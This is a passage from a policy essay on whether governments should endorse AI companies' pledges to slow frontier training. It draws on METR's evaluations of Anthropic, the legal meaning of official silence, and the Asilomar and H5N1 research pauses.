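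### What evaluators can find without a government

METR had already shown how much a private evaluator can achieve. From mid-August to late October, it studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, describes this project as separate from the embedded evaluators. METR found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

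METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold and that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. METR could publish this without officials endorsing anything.

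METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. That worry is reasonable. A public inspector with a duty of secrecy could help by examining the redacted evidence on everyone's behalf, but government praise for the pledge would not give anyone the power to do so.

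Private evaluators cannot make a company stop, either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards at a threshold were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February. By November, its management was free to decide what to do about METR's findings.

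### How to read a government's silence

A company may take silence as consent, and under international law silence sometimes counts as consent. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, partly because Thailand had failed for decades to object to a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side, despite having a clear interest in objecting and many chances to do so. Under American antitrust law, however, officials' tacit approval did not protect the oil companies in the Socony case.

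Silence is informative when a government would probably have spoken if it had a view. Take a company that considers it equally likely that an administration approves of its pledge, opposes it or does not care. It expects an administration that approves to speak within a month 50 per cent of the time, one that opposes the pledge 80 per cent, and an indifferent one 10 per cent. After a silent month, the probability of indifference rises from a third to

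0.9 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.56.

The probability of approval falls slightly, to about 0.31, and the probability of opposition falls to about 0.13. These numbers are invented, but they show why silence from a president who comments often is more reassuring than silence from an agency that never comments on possible cases. If the agency would stay silent regardless of its view, its silence should not change the company's estimate.

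Silence is also more informative when officials have had an obvious occasion to speak. Burnham's office left the pledges out of its November statement just after he had spoken to Amodei. The omission looks deliberate, although he may have been reluctant to comment on one American company. The coming recommendations from Clayton's task force will be another such occasion. If they cover incident reports and auditors but not the pace of training, companies can fairly conclude that the administration does not intend to help with pacing.

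Silence only adds risk when companies need an answer before they can act. Four developers considering a joint delay may each ask a lawyer what the Justice Department's silence means. If one lawyer interprets it as consent but another expects a lawsuit, the company advised to expect a lawsuit stays out, and any pledge conditional on its participation fails. The company told it has consent could still be sued by private plaintiffs, who generally have four years to bring an antitrust claim.

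A government that has decided to keep its distance should therefore say so. Sacks bluntly told companies to stop pretending that they needed permission, which at least gave them a reason not to wait for help. An official could make the same point more usefully by also saying which kinds of cooperation the law already allows.

### A pledge that belongs to one president

A government's endorsement can tie a pledge to the party in power. The political scientist Frances Lee found that American senators divided more sharply along party lines when the president took up an issue, even if the issue had little to do with the usual disputes between left and right. Opponents have a reason to deny a president a success, and if limiting frontier training became a president's signature policy, some legislators who might have supported it could turn against it for that reason alone.

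Climate policy offers a more encouraging case. In 2015 the Obama White House gathered promises from 154 companies to cut emissions and support a global climate agreement. In June 2017 Trump announced he would withdraw the United States from that agreement. Within days, hundreds of companies had joined cities, states and universities in a declaration called "We Are Still In". Companies can evidently keep supporting a goal in public after a president abandons it, though signing the declaration did not prove that they cut their emissions.

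The White House accord is more vulnerable to a change of president than Anthropic's delay, because Trump has made it his own. A Democratic president taking office in January 2029 might discard it because it was Trump's project, and a company tired of paying auditors could use the change as an excuse to stop. Anthropic can break its own pledge too, but it would not have that excuse.

Keeping official distance gives the pledges only limited protection from party politics. Trump has called efforts to slow AI a conspiracy, while Sanders demands a pause, so voters may come to see slowing AI as a left-wing cause even if no official endorses a company's pledge. Support from senators of both parties would probably do more to prevent this than silence would.

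### When scientists stopped their own work

Biologists have twice paused dangerous research before any law required it. In neither case did officials keep their distance for long.

The first pause, on experiments combining DNA, led to the Asilomar conference. In a July 1974 letter, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The group worked under the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee on the risks, which it did that October.

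Biologists appear to have observed the pause almost everywhere until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they replaced it with provisional safety rules. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the scientists it funded, which banned some experiments and allowed others in laboratories with suitable containment. This strengthened the safeguards, but the pause had already ended. The guidelines did not bind companies that worked without NIH money, and even university scientists with NIH funding did not always obey them. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved piece.

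In the second case, officials were involved from the start. Two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 an American government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone copy the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in such research to give time for discussion. They probably also hoped to avoid stricter controls.

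The pause lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they said that those with U.S. funding should wait until the government had set its conditions, which it did the following month. After safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government imposed its own pause in October 2014. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. It lifted the funding ban in December 2017 and introduced a new review process.

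Neither case supports permanent distance, since Berg's group invited the government in and the flu researchers wanted official rules so that they could resume. But the 1974 pause does support letting the people who do the work act first. Berg's colleagues could tell that the request was sincere without a president's endorsement, because the scientists making it were giving up their own experiments. The NIH could then enforce rules that most of the field had already accepted.

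Frontier AI employees might pledge to pause their work without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge inspired by biologists' recent decision not to create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Each signer would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months once enough employees at every frontier laboratory had signed. A website would show running totals but keep the names secret until then. The proposal argues that even a failed pledge could help the case for regulation by showing that researchers were reluctant to act on their own.

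An American endorsement could put the signers in China at risk because, according to the proposal, they would probably face more scrutiny from their government than researchers elsewhere. But foreign employees in the United States would need government help, because those on a common type of work visa have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Congress could extend that deadline for anyone dismissed for refusing work on safety grounds, without mentioning the pledge.

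### Helping without taking ownership

That visa rule would be an example of a mixed policy, in which a government supplies what companies or researchers lack but leaves the pledge to them. Four other mixed policies are worth considering, though each involves a trade-off.

The government could meet the companies' most serious need by giving them legal clearance without praise. A business review letter could do this for a particular delay, but it would not stop private lawsuits. Stronger protections are harder to give quietly because they require an official finding of danger or a vote in Congress. Congress could instead pass a general law, before any particular pledge exists, that protects temporary safety delays in any industry if outsiders can check them. It would then be endorsing a procedure rather than a particular pledge, but it could not tailor the conditions to AI, and other industries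 might abuse the protection.

A government could also fund verification without writing the pledge. A public fund, perhaps financed by a levy on developers, could pay evaluators so that they did not depend on the companies they examine. Officials would give up control over what the evaluators check. If a company promised very little, the fund would still pay for an accurate report of how little it had done. The government would also have to decide whether its officials may see redacted evidence. Without access, they would know hardly more than the public, but giving them access would lead foreign developers to suspect the evaluators of working for the state.

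If the government withholds support until the companies have agreed on a pledge, the pledge remains their own, but a dangerous model could arrive in the meantime. Suppose a joint pledge has a 50 per cent chance of holding if the government backs it at once, and 65 per cent if the government waits. Waiting is better only if the chance that a dangerous model arrives during the delay is below 1 − 0.50/0.65, or about 23 per cent. Someone who shares Amodei's fears might put that chance higher. A sensible version of this approach would offer legal clearance for the talks first and public support only for the result.

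Joint support from rival governments would do the most to remove the suspicion that a pledge has a hidden sponsor. If Washington and Beijing welcomed the same pledge on the same day, neither could easily portray it as the other's trick. Something similar happened in May 2014, when all five nuclear powers signed the protocol to the Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone together, less than two months after Russia annexed Crimea. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

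Joint endorsement by the United States and China would give each government a veto over the terms. China would probably demand easier access to chips, and either side could withdraw its support during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan. Companies that waited for both governments might never start limiting training. They could avoid this by starting with a short delay of their own and asking for joint support only to extend it.
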